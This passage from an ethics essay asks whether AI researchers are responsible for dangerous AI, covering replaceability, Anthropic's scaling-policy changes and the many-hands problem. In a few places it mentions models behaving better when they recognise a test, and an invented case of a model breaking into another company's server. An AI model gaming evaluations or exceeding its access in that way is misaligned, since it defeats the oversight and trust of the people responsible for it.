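Numbers help in judging whether someone else would do the same work. MacAskill starts with a charity doctor who saves ten lives a week in a job that many people want. If her replacement would save nine, her taking the job saves one extra life a week.

That calculation assumes that the charity certainly fills the post, and at once. Let *C* be what a researcher contributes during the time she would hold a post, and *R* what her replacement would contribute if he held it for all of that time. Let *p* be the probability that the laboratory hires anyone, and *d* the share of the time for which the post stands empty first. Her net effect is then

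*C* − *p*(1 − *d*)*R*.

The table applies this to two researchers who would each stay for two years. All the numbers are invented. Each contribution is the number of days by which the researcher's work brings forward the laboratory's next major model.

| | Junior engineer | Rare specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Own contribution (*C*) | 10 days | 60 days |
| Replacement's contribution (*R*) | 10 days | 30 days |
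| Chance that the laboratory hires someone (*p*) | 95% | 70% |
| Share of the time the post is empty (*d*) | 10% | 25% |
| Net effect | 1.45 days | 44.25 days |

The junior engineer's replacement would be exactly as good as she is, but about 15% of her contribution still depends on her, because without her the post might stay empty for ten weeks or never be filled. The specialist has a far weaker excuse. Although she contributes only six times as much as the junior engineer, the part that depends on her is about thirty times as large.

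If the junior engineer's replacement were keener and would contribute 12 days, the engineer's net effect would be −0.26 days. She would slow the work slightly by taking the job, as the older chemist suggested George would. But she would have to be sure that the other candidate was that much better, because at 11 days her net effect would be positive.

Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, criticised the simple comparison with one replacement because each person who moves leaves a gap that someone else may fill, creating a chain of replacements. Suppose the specialist's replacement comes from a rival laboratory, which loses 20 days of progress even after filling his old post. If a day of progress matters equally at either place, the replacement's move adds only 10 days to the field instead of 30, and the specialist's net effect on the field rises to 54.75 days. A researcher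 whom her company can easily replace may therefore be much harder for the field to replace.

Hinton's excuse that someone else would have done the work doesn't account for delay. He worked on neural networks through years when few others thought them promising. Somebody else would probably have made them work eventually, but perhaps years later.

The size of the harm matters as well. MacAskill used replaceability to defend lucrative but controversial jobs, such as some in finance, for people who give most of their pay to charity. A blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre cites a Wall Street veteran who thinks that everyone in the business of packaging mortgages into securities would have to give away more than they ever earned to undo the harm. If someone else would have done exactly the same trades, that sum doesn't matter. But if only 85% of the harm would have happened anyway, the trader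 is still responsible for 15% of a very large harm. Similarly, an engineer who speeds up AI by only a day and a half is, by her own estimate, bringing forward something terrible if she believes, as Evan Hubinger does, that AI has more than a one in ten chance of killing everyone.

These estimates are easily biased, because the researcher rarely meets the person who would have had her job and has a strong motive to imagine someone talented, eager and immediately available. It is better to ask her manager how long it took to fill her post.

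### What high pay implies

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes the temptation for an OpenAI researcher who recognises the danger. If she stays away, OpenAI or Google will probably destroy the world anyway, and if she joins, she gets a "six-to-seven-figure" salary. The book says this kind of explanation for why people build AI is somewhat overdone.

Salaries at the two ends of the six- to seven-figure range suggest different things about how replaceable a researcher is. A company has no reason to pay someone millions if another person would do the same work for a few hundred thousand. When it offers millions, it is betting that the next best candidate would contribute much less, or that it could not find one in time. In terms of the formula, it is betting on a large gap between *C* and *R*. A researcher who negotiates such a salary by arguing that she is irreplaceable should not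 also tell her friends that anyone could do her work.

Pay is still an imperfect guide. A laboratory may pay a great deal to stop someone from joining a rival, in which case her value to the company exceeds her effect on the field. It may be paying for what she knows about a competitor's methods, or trying to impress investors. MacAskill also points out that a controversial job can pay more because fewer people want it. That weakens the excuse, since a refusal is more likely to leave the post empty when few people are willing to take it.

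Modest pay doesn't show that a person is easy to replace, either. A young researcher may have an idea whose value neither she nor her employer has noticed.

### The killer with a rival waiting

Suppose a gang boss wants a man dead by midnight and has two killers available. If the first refuses, the second will shoot the man at the same time and in the same way. The first accepts. His victim is no worse off than if he had refused, yet hardly anyone would say he did nothing wrong. The replaceability argument applies to him as much as to any engineer, so there must be a flaw in the claim that an act is wrong only if it makes things worse.

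One can object that killers intend their victims' deaths, while AI researchers intend no harm. MacAskill draws a similar distinction. He does not defend what he calls reprehensible careers, such as working as a hit man or a concentration camp guard, and says the harm in merely controversial careers is often a side effect that people foresee but do not intend.

Intention can't be the whole explanation, though. Suppose a lorry driver dumps toxic waste in a river for money, and another driver would have done it if he had refused. He hopes nobody downstream will fall ill, but most people would still blame him if someone did.

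MacAskill has an answer that would apply to the driver. His example is an altruistic engineer at a petrochemical company whose replacement would cause at least as much pollution. Nobody is worse off because she takes the job, and the people she donates to are better off, so the potential victims would ask her to take it if they understood the situation. Similarly, if the driver gave his fee to a clinic downstream, the villagers would have reason to prefer him to his rival. But people can prefer an outcome and still hold a grievance against whoever brings it about. The villagers might be glad of the clinic and still think that both drivers should have refused.

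That is roughly the view of those who think complicity is wrong even when it changes nothing. They hold that a person who knowingly takes part in a wrong shares in it, even if someone else was willing to take their place. The first killer caused the death by the test of causation used earlier for Mara, and the rival who stayed at home did not. This fits backward-looking responsibility well, because we blame people for what they did and seldom ask whether someone else would have done it.

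Complicity is also too broad a test, since almost everyone who pays taxes or buys clothes contributes to some harm that would happen anyway. The philosopher Mark Budolfson argues that existing theories based on duties rather than consequences don't plausibly explain what individuals must do in such cases. He proposes a reason against acting that is stronger the more essential harm is to the act. Harm is essential to a contract killing and nearly essential to chemical weapons research. The reason against capabilities research would usually be much weaker, because the same improvement helps a model to answer a doctor's question and to break into a hospital's network. The comparison with weapons is harder to reject for someone convinced that the research will end in catastrophe whatever people use it for.

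### The consequentialist's reply

Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, have a good answer to much of this. Glover discussed a line from Alexander Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture, in which the Russian novelist said that a simple, brave person can refuse to take part in lies, so that even if falsehood comes to rule the world, it does not do so through him. Glover admired people who live by this principle but thought it could lead them to the wrong choice, because their refusal to take part in wrongdoing may harm other people.

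He retold a story from *The Brothers Karamazov* about a wicked old woman in a lake of fire. Her one good deed was giving a beggar an onion, and an angel uses it to pull her out. When other sinners catch hold of her, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks. Someone who cares too much about his own virtue may be behaving like her.

In Williams's other famous case, Jim, a visitor to a small South American town, finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. Their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim will shoot one himself. If Jim refuses, all twenty will die. MacAskill notes that even Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot, and objected mainly to the idea that the answer was obvious. MacAskill also gives a real-life example, Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately made them inefficient, and used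 the money to save 1,200 Jews. Anyone who thinks it is always wrong to work for an evil organisation has to explain why Schindler acted well.

Both examples show that taking part can be right when it does a great deal of good. But Jim saves nineteen people and Schindler saved far more, so neither man's defence is that his choice made no difference. A researcher who wants to use the same defence must say whom she is saving. She might answer that her laboratory is more careful than its rivals, but that is a different argument from saying that someone else would have done the work, and it needs its own evidence.

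Consequentialists can reply that no real rival to the hired killer is certain to succeed. Even a small chance that the victim would have lived is a strong reason to refuse, and a man who takes such contracts helps to sustain a market for murder. They can also judge the person separately from the act, as Glover did, and say that the killer has a terrible character even in the imaginary case where the victim was certain to die anyway. These replies give the right verdict in practice, but they are an odd explanation of what the killer did wrong, because they are mostly about chances and markets and very little about the man he shot.

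### Leaving and doing safety research

The same calculation applies to people who leave. If the junior engineer resigns in protest, her laboratory's next model will arrive about a day and a half later, unless her example moves others. If she believes her work does no harm because she is replaceable, she can't coherently also believe that her resignation would be a heavy blow to the project, or that she must stay because her team depends on her.

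The same reasoning applies to good work. MacAskill first used it to discount the achievements of charity workers, and it applies equally to safety researchers. Samuel Marks stays at Anthropic because he hopes his research will make the worst outcomes less likely. The difference he makes is the value of that research minus the value of what the next person in his post would have done. That difference may be small if many able people are competing for few safety research posts. It may be most of the research's value if there are too few able people to fill the posts, or if he is pursuing an idea that nobody else would have tried.

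If someone else would have done the work, a researcher's own contribution to the benefits of capabilities research is also smaller. An engineer who expects her model to help cure cancer can take credit for the cure only to the extent that she would accept blame for a disaster. When the results are good, people tend to forget that someone else would have done the same work.

80,000 Hours, which MacAskill and Todd founded to help people choose careers that do good, came to rely less on replaceability. Its article *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) gives the example of a journalist who writes about neglected social issues. Most journalists in her place would have written about something else, so her stories would very likely not exist without her. MacAskill also became more cautious about harmful work. In *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*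 (2017), he concluded that a career that directly causes significant harm is a mistake in the vast majority of cases, even when its benefits seem greater than the harm.

### Excuse, mitigation and guide

The fact that someone else would have done the work fully excuses a researcher only if the researcher thinks that results are all that matter, the replacement would start at once and do as much harm, and refusing would influence nobody. Few researchers can know that all of this is true in their case, and a highly paid specialist can be fairly sure that it isn't. People who think complicity is wrong in itself will reject the excuse even when all these conditions are met.

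Replaceability works better as mitigation than as an excuse. A junior engineer who reasonably believed that refusing would achieve almost nothing has shown less disregard for other people than a specialist who knew that the project would stall without her. But the belief counts in the engineer's favour only if it was part of her reason for staying. The test is whether she would leave, or at least think hard about leaving, if she learned that her laboratory could not replace her for two years.

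The calculation is useful to someone who is still choosing a job, whatever she thinks about blame. The junior engineer's choice changes the model's completion date by a day and a half, so what she would do elsewhere with those two years may matter more than what she would do at the laboratory. Glover's weapons scientist was in the same position. If the engineer could work on a problem that few others would take up, she has a strong reason to turn the laboratory down. The specialist faces the same question, but she also has to account for the 44 days by which her own choice changes the date.

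## Can building dangerous AI be justified as the way to make it safer?

A researcher who says that someone else would have done her work is claiming to make no difference. Many people at Anthropic make the stronger claim that the world is safer because they take part. The participation argument is that careful people should build dangerous AI because less careful people otherwise will. It is an argument for people who fear what they are building, since someone who thinks catastrophe very unlikely could justify her work by its medical and economic benefits alone.

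### The argument and its premises

Olson, in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, quotes an Anthropic post from June 2026 about recursive self-improvement. It said that slowing down would be good, but that if this "lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically, it could leave everyone less safe". She also quotes Dario Amodei's wish to "pull the ecosystem along with us", and Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) describes his hope that Anthropic's size would help him influence the industry. Together these statements suggest an argument with four premises:

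1. If careful people stay out, others will build the technology anyway.
2. A careful laboratory is less likely than its rivals to cause a catastrophe.
3. A laboratory at the front can influence the others.
4. Its taking part speeds up the field only a little.

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours has worked out the third premise in the most detail. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, revised August 2024), it says that a responsible company could test its models for danger and credibly warn others, share what it learns about safety, use early and safe systems for safety research, and lobby for helpful laws. Most of this works better with the most capable models, so the company has to keep building them, which 80,000 Hours calls a tightrope.

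It also gives two reasons why acceleration may do less harm than it seems. The world's supply of chips would keep growing during a slowdown, so progress might be more sudden when it resumed. A responsible company that moves quickly might also discourage reckless newcomers. It still describes "don't do work where a primary effect is to accelerate progress" as a fairly reasonable rule of thumb, with exceptions.

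In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent years studying catastrophic risk from AI, explained why he was leaving a charitable funder to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. He thought AI had at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic might play an important part in this. He thought no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and he did not think that better medicine or economic growth could currently justify the risk. He wrote that the "only viable justifications" for trying to build superintelligence appeal to the possibility that someone else will do it anyway.

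Carlsmith felt worse about a world without Anthropic than about the present one, though he noted that a fair comparison has to include what its staff would otherwise be doing. He was less sure than he wanted to be that the company does good overall. But he did not think his decision to work there depended on this, because a particular job can reduce danger even inside a harmful organisation. He warned that a new employee, by default, strengthens whatever the organisation already does. A pretraining researcher's work does this, so her justification depends much more than Carlsmith's on the company doing good overall.

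### A break-even calculation

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if the careful laboratory leads and 20% if anyone else does. If the careful laboratory stays out, the risk is 20%. If it takes part and has a 40% chance of leading, the risk is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 20% = 16%, which is 4 percentage points lower.

An extra competitor also makes everyone hurry, which leaves less time for safety work. If this adds 4 points to the risk, it cancels the gain, and if it adds more, the laboratory has made the world more dangerous even though it was as careful as it claimed.

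In general, taking part reduces the danger only if *q*(*R* − *r*) is greater than *a*, where *q* is the careful laboratory's chance of leading, *r* is the risk if it leads, *R* is the risk if a rival leads, and *a* is the risk that acceleration adds. In the table, one of the invented numbers changes at a time.

| Assumption | Most that acceleration can add before taking part does harm |
|---|---|
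| Original numbers | 4 points |
| The careful laboratory's own risk is 15% | 2 points |
| Its chance of leading is 20% | 2 points |
| Rivals' risk is 15% | 2 points |
| Rivals' risk is 30% | 8 points |

The careful laboratory's case would be stronger if it influenced its rivals. If its example led them to cut their own risk from 20% to 18%, taking part would lower the overall risk by another 1.2 percentage points, because rivals would still lead 60% of the time.

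Nobody can measure any of these quantities. Evan Hubinger's and Marcus Williams's estimates of the overall risk differ by far more than the 4 points at stake here. They might still agree on how much the risk differs between laboratories, but that estimate is largely a judgment about colleagues and competitors. In posts that The Tribune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reproduces, Jacob Coxon called joining the race a "hubristic gamble" and wrote that rushing to solve alignment should require "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available". That standard may be too strict, because staying out is a gamble too, but a company that exposes everyone else to the risk should need more than a slightly favourable guess.

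### Shaya Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on reinforcement learning for models that operate computers, and later led a team that ran internal research infrastructure. He resigned in the late summer of 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. He explained his change of view in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) on 26 November, after what he describes as hundreds of conversations with people at other laboratories, in AI safety and in the media.

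He thinks that Anthropic began from a sincere premise and hires altruistic people, and that Amodei cares immensely about the world. But he worries that believing Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good makes keeping it ahead seem like a good deed in itself, and so makes compromises that keep it there easier to justify. He grew disturbed by how much it took for the company to make any decision that might cause it to fall behind.

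Zarkesh traces the effect through Anthropic's strategy. At first the company was unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. Later it planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually it saw pushing towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. He thinks safety policies also gave way to competition. One of his examples is zero data retention, under which a company does not store what business customers send to its models. Stored data can help a company detect misuse. Anthropic decided to end zero data retention, then reversed the decision.

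The letter's most original point is that Anthropic has a reason to keep thinking badly of its rivals, OpenAI and Sam Altman in particular, because it justifies its speed largely by saying that it does not trust others to lead. In the table, someone who puts rivals' risk at 30% instead of 15% calculates a benefit from taking part that is four times as large, without having learned anything new about her own laboratory.

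Zarkesh says that the same incentive affected him. He had been proud of his work, and the thought that it might have made the world worse deeply unsettled him. That thought became harder to dismiss as competitors came to share many of Anthropic's concerns. He says that in this position, "becoming less cynical about other people means becoming less comfortable with your own actions". His colleagues were intelligent and well-intentioned and shared many of his biases, which made those biases hard to see. He did not realize how motivated his reasoning had been until he had left.

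He credits Anthropic with setting precedents for safety and transparency, publishing valuable alignment research, working with politicians on regulation, and doing an enormous amount to make people aware of the risks. He also praises its recent sacrifices, including the delay to its next pretraining run. Yet he finds its overall effect hard to justify. He thinks it has sped up the race by advancing the frontier, giving Chinese developers models to distil, and pressuring OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement. He also thinks its hawkish view of competitors and China has hampered cooperation.

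Even if the careful laboratory didn't speed up development by joining the race, it could raise the risk by making cooperation less likely. Suppose an agreement among the laboratories would cut the risk to 5%, whichever laboratory led. Suppose also that the chance of an agreement is 40% if the careful laboratory stays out, but only 10% if it joins and treats its rivals as untrustworthy. The risk is then 14% if it stays out and 14.9% if it joins. With these numbers, joining raises the risk only if it cuts the chance of an agreement from 40% to below about 18%.

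Zarkesh thinks Anthropic could do a great deal of good from its present position if it stopped relying on a pessimistic view of its competitors, and he doesn't ask it to close. He calls OpenAI's publication of its perplexity scores a "true olive branch", but concedes that OpenAI may favour limits based on perplexity because they would suit it. There are reasonable objections to every possible limit on progress, so Anthropic may struggle to tell whether it opposes one because the limit is flawed or because Anthropic would fall behind. Faisal (2026) reports in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* that Zarkesh also wants Amodei and Altman to talk directly. Anthropic declined to comment on the letter, according to a Business Insider report that Faisal cites.

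In a discussion of Carlsmith's essay, an Anthropic employee had already conceded part of the point about bias, listing a stable, high-status job, the social environment and the pleasure of having inside knowledge as pressures on their own judgment. Carlsmith hoped to protect himself by staying in contact with people who disagree with him. He had also published his main views on AI before he joined Anthropic, so others can check whether his views drift towards the company's.

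Zarkesh is credible about his own motives because he is admitting something unflattering about work he was proud of. His claims about acceleration are less well supported. He names plausible causes but does not estimate their size, and OpenAI and Google already had strong reasons to automate research. A kinder view of OpenAI also makes it easier for him to believe that he was right to leave, although a convenient belief can be true. Anthropic's distrust of OpenAI had some basis. Until May 2024, as 80,000 Hours recounts, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it.

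### The promise to pause

Olson objects that if Anthropic follows the participation argument, "nothing could make it stop", because any danger it discovers in its own models becomes another reason not to let someone less careful build them first. She wrote this in September 2026, and Anthropic later decided to postpone a pretraining run. This voluntary delay shows that the company can slow down, but it doesn't show what would make it stop in the future.

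Anthropic once had a fairly clear answer. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect from September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which said Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. A researcher could cite that commitment as proof that being careful meant something specific.

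The policy was also good evidence for the premise that being at the frontier gives a company influence. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that 11 other companies adopted similar frameworks, which then became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A small company that wasn't at the frontier would probably have had much less effect.

But the promise was weaker than it sounded. Williams and Freund point to a footnote that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, broadened this exception. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection, though Anthropic promised to argue for government action if it did so.

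Anthropic removed the commitment to pause in version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026. Its main reason was that the total risk depends on every developer. It argued that if it stopped while others continued, less responsible companies could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic was using the participation argument to justify dropping a promise that had made that argument more convincing.

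A company also has an incentive to decide that its model hasn't crossed a threshold when crossing it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Two weeks before rewriting its policy, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, which it had defined as fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Version 3.0 of the policy then replaced that threshold with a higher one and no longer required Anthropic to show that it had dealt with the risks of a model that crossed the old one.

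A critic could say that Anthropic moved the line just before reaching it. In Anthropic's defence, it had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 without waiting for the model to cross the line. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also denied that the earlier policy had ever been binding. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he expected people to be upset by the move away from "binding ourselves to the mast", but said that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. One commenter on the LessWrong forum objected that it would be strange if an earlier statement that developers would delay "if needed" had silently meant only if others delayed too.

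Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added public risk reports every three to six months, which also cover some models it uses only internally. It now publishes a list of safety goals, but doesn't promise to meet them. Stronger protection against theft by foreign governments became a recommendation for the whole industry. The old policy started from strict future safeguards that Anthropic could lower if competitors had weaker ones, while the new one starts from weaker safeguards that Anthropic strengthens if others do or if it has a clear lead.

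Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to favor it, because they preferred an honest statement to a promise that Anthropic probably wouldn't have kept. They still worry that other companies will copy the retreat without adding the new reports. They also argue that a company that blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation. thezvi is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, saying that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and will instead rely on arguments that it finds reasonable itself.

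The rewrite makes the premise about carefulness less certain. If Anthropic adopts its strictest safeguards only when it has a clear lead, it differs least from its competitors when the race is close. Suppose that half the time the careful laboratory leads, its margin is so thin that it behaves like everyone else. Its 40% chance of leading then includes only a 20% chance of leading carefully, and taking part lowers the risk by 2 points instead of 4.

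Version 3.1, of April 2026, states that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, and it did so in November. Employees must therefore trust executives' judgment, where before they could rely at least partly on a rule. In an interview that a reader quotes beneath Carlsmith's essay, Karnofsky said he would want no part in building an AI that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, whether he stopped would depend on what a pause could achieve politically. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

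These answers show that people who accept the participation argument can imagine stopping. A researcher who relies on that argument could also write down, before she is under pressure, which findings about her lab or its rivals would make her leave.

### Safety work that also advances capabilities

Safety researchers' work seems easier to justify, since they can try to lower the risk from whichever models their company builds. According to 80,000 Hours, access to stronger models, more compute and knowledgeable colleagues may let them do better work than they could outside the company.

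Alignment research may also speed up AI development. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Many researchers regard it as an alignment technique because it helps make models do what people want. But it also made models far more useful to customers, and 80,000 Hours says it arguably sped up the whole field. The organization guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk overall, but adds that researchers disagree sharply about which projects do. Carlsmith thinks some people in AI safety have worried too much about this kind of acceleration.

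The break-even example shows why it matters who uses the research. Suppose a safety team finds a method that lowers the risk from the leading laboratory's models by 1 point if that laboratory uses it. If the careful laboratory keeps the method to itself, the overall risk falls by 0.4 points, because it has a 40% chance of leading. If the method also makes its product more attractive, and the extra revenue speeds up the race enough to add 0.5 points, the team has done slight harm. If all the laboratories adopt the method and the acceleration stays the same, the method lowers the risk by a full point, and the team has achieved a net reduction of 0.5 points. Publishing a method can speed up rivals too, but a safety researcher still has a strong reason to ask whether her employer will let others use what she finds. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective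 Altruism Forum, warns that staff may be under binding agreements not to take important alignment insights elsewhere.

The post also expresses doubt that one more researcher would substantially improve the odds. That may be true, but a small reduction in an enormous danger can still be worth a career, and 80,000 Hours notes that these jobs can be very hard to fill. It matters more whether the work addresses the danger the researcher fears. Carlsmith questions whether his own job does, because most of the extinction risk may come from systems that disobey their instructions, however well they are written.

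Safety work can also remove a reason to stop. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic could continue to stronger models once it had the required safeguards, so the people who built those safeguards were also helping to make the next training run possible. Safety researchers therefore share some responsibility for the pace of development, though this isn't a reason to build poor safeguards. Their presence may also reassure outsiders. Carlsmith published his reasons for joining Anthropic partly so that nobody would take the move as a general endorsement of the company.

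### Dirty hands

Philosophers use the phrase "dirty hands" for cases in which a person does wrong to achieve a result that seems to require it. The phrase comes from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre, and the political theorist Michael Walzer made the problem famous in 1973. One of his examples is a politician who orders the torture of a captured rebel to find bombs that will soon explode in apartment buildings. Walzer thought the politician might be right to give the order but would still be guilty of a wrong, and that a good politician would know this and feel guilty.

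Carlsmith's essay expresses some of this unease. He thinks taking the job may be the best way for him to help, but he also writes that "this is not a game humanity is ready to play". In most versions of the participation argument, a lower overall risk fully justifies taking part and leaves no remaining wrong.

The comparison also exposes weaknesses in the argument. Walzer's politician holds public office, and the people he acts for can remove him. Nobody elected the laboratories, and Carlsmith himself believes that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone. By joining the race to build dangerous AI, a laboratory also helps create the emergency it is responding to. Britain had not created the danger it faced when it began bombing German cities, which Walzer defended with great reluctance on the grounds that a Nazi victory was both horrifying and close.

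Walzer also thought the justification ended once Germany no longer seemed likely to win, yet the bombing continued and grew heavier. If fear of a reckless rival justifies building dangerous AI, that justification likewise weakens when the rival becomes more careful or offers a workable agreement. Zarkesh thinks this has begun to happen and that Anthropic finds it hard to notice.

Bernard Williams, whose chemist George refused to work on weapons, was more tolerant of dirty hands in politics. He thought that people who would never do anything morally disagreeable could not seriously pursue even the moral aims of politics. But he wanted politicians who hated doing such things, because only they were likely to avoid them when they were unnecessary. On this view, a researcher's unease about her work is useful, and she should not try to get rid of it. Zarkesh's experience suggests that keeping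 it is difficult. His unease eventually helped make him leave, but for a long time he found it easier to relieve the feeling by thinking worse of OpenAI.

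## Who is responsible when thousands of people, and AI systems, do the work?

A researcher who remains uneasy still has to work out what she is responsible for. Thousands of people contribute to a frontier model, including the engineers who run the chips, the contractors who rate its answers and the executives who decide when to release it. AI systems now do much of the work too. If the model helps someone attack a hospital, as in the hypothetical case of Mara, most of these people can truthfully say that they contributed only a little.

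### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision in so many ways that it is hard to say who is morally responsible. Thompson thought that the usual responses, blaming whoever is in charge or blaming the whole institution, distorted the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each person helped cause the outcome and acted knowingly and freely.

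The philosopher Ibo van de Poel thinks there can be cases with no individual culprit to find. *The Problem of Many Hands* (van de Poel, Nihlén Fahlquist and colleagues, 2011) defined the problem as a gap in the distribution of responsibility. According to *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his later book says the gap arises when it is reasonable to hold a group responsible for an outcome but not any of its members. If a laboratory hides who approved a release, outsiders face Thompson's difficulty, but there is no gap, because somebody did approve it.

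A careful description of what went wrong can make the gap smaller. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, gives the example of an oil spill. Perhaps no individual caused the whole disaster, but particular people failed to take the usual precautions when they drilled the well. In Mara's case, it may be quite easy to identify who decided not to test whether the model could break into a hospital's network, even if it is impossible to say who caused the patients' deaths.

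Thompson concedes that even after each person has received the blame they deserve, the harm may be far greater than their mistakes seem to add up to. An engineer who skips a test because she is in a hurry has done something wrong, but the consequences may be far worse than her mistake.

### Who could have known

TU Delft's engineering lecture *The Problem of Many Hands* describes a new material for firefighters' clothing that becomes carcinogenic when it touches washing powder. One employee develops cancer and dies. Four people are involved, including the director who hired the designer and the person who cleaned the clothes, and the lecture concludes that none of them is individually responsible.

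Whether that is right depends on what they could have known. If no chemist at the time could have predicted the reaction, the death was an accident. But suppose the reaction was in the textbooks. The designer could have asked how the fire brigade would wash the clothes, and the director could have asked whether anyone had tested them in a laundry. Each looked at only part of the problem and could have learned the rest by asking one question. Van de Poel says in Quartz's *When a company does something wrong* that knowing and being able to know are different conditions, with "all shades in between".

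In large organisations, the facts that would reveal a problem are often split between teams. Suppose one team at a laboratory knows that its new model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, and another knows that the tests used before release contain phrases the model has seen many times. Anyone who knew both facts would distrust the test results, but neither team has any reason to suspect what the other knows. It would be unfair to blame either team for missing the conclusion, but the manager who organised the work so that they never shared what they knew may deserve blame.

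Thompson holds executives to that standard. An executive is responsible for a mistake she did not foresee if she should have known that such mistakes were likely, for example because her staff had strong incentives to finish quickly. Laboratories now publish reports on the risks of their own models, so their staff would struggle to claim that nobody could have known about a danger those reports describe.

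### Parfit and the harmless torturers

People who know the danger may still think their own part is too small to matter. Derek Parfit argued against this idea in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. He imagined a thousand torturers who each have one victim. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times, and each turn increases the victim's pain by too little to notice, but by the end the victim is in agony.

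Then the torturers change their method. Each now presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse. If only noticeable effects counted, a thousand people could torture a thousand others without anyone doing wrong. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, at least when the person acting knows that enough others are doing the same.

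The philosopher Shelly Kagan doubted that the case is possible as described. He argued that if the victim goes from comfort to agony, at least one press must change how the victim feels. Each torturer therefore risks making that difference, which is reason enough not to press the button.

Many improvements to AI models resemble the button presses in Parfit's torturer example. Saving half a percent of the computing power in a training run won't noticeably change what a model can do, but a few hundred such savings will. The torturers, however, are certain to cause pain and do no good, while AI researchers produce benefits and an uncertain danger. Parfit's argument therefore shows only that if the whole project is wrong, a contributor can't defend herself by pointing out how little she added.

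A researcher's responsibility may also depend on what her colleagues believe. *Being implicated*, a philosophical paper on guilt, describes a man named Adam who pours a little solvent into a lake, knowing it is toxic. Many others pour in the same solvent because a normally reliable source has told them it is harmless. Together they pour in far more than enough to kill the fish, so Adam's amount makes no difference. According to the paper, people may fittingly resent his recklessness but not hold the death of the fish against him, because the others did nothing wrong. By that reasoning, a researcher who fears catastrophe but works among people who reasonably believe the project is safe would be guilty of recklessness, though perhaps not of the catastrophe.

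### Dividing a harm by 1,000

A contributor might try to calculate her share of the expected deaths from a disaster. Suppose 1,000 people contribute equally to a model, and the model has a 2% chance of causing a disaster that kills 5,000 people. The expected number of deaths is 0.02 × 5,000 = 100, so her share is 0.1. If the disaster would instead kill all eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 160 million, and her one-thousandth share is 160,000.

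The calculation is useful for correcting the feeling that a small fraction must be negligible, but it is a poor guide to what she should do. Parfit showed why with an imaginary choice between two rescues. A hundred miners are trapped, and it takes four people to save them. If you are one of the four, your share is 25 lives. You could instead save ten people elsewhere on your own, and a fifth person is ready to take your place with the miners. You should save the ten, even though your share would be smaller, because the miners will live anyway.

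In the second rescue there is no fifth person, and you could save fifty people by going elsewhere. Fifty is more than your share of 25, but you should stay with the miners because all hundred will die if you leave. Shares give the wrong answer in both rescues because they don't measure what would change if you acted differently.

The same problem arises if a project needs a minimum number of people. Suppose the project goes ahead only if at least 900 of the 1,000 researchers stay. One researcher's choice is decisive only if exactly 899 of the others stay. If she thinks any number from 800 to 999 is equally likely, the chance of this is 1 in 200. By staying, she adds 100 ÷ 200 = 0.5 expected deaths in the smaller disaster, five times her equal share. If she is certain everyone else will stay, she adds none.

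Dividing responsibility equally also hides differences in power. A chief executive who can postpone the release bears more responsibility than an engineer who fixed a faulty cable. Nor does each person's blame shrink just because more people take part. If two people push a car over a cliff with someone inside, each is guilty of murder. If blame were divided by the number of people involved, a laboratory could halve everyone's guilt by doubling its staff.

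### How people stop feeling responsible

A person can understand these arguments and still feel nothing. The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term "moral disengagement" for the ways people avoid guilt when they violate their own standards, and he described eight mechanisms. All the sentences in the right-hand column are invented.

| Mechanism | What the person does | Invented sentence from an AI team |
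|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | Presents the harmful act as a service to a higher purpose | "Every week we save brings a cancer cure closer." |
| Euphemistic labelling | Uses mild or technical words for it | "We saw some unexpected tool use." (The model had broken into another company's server.) |
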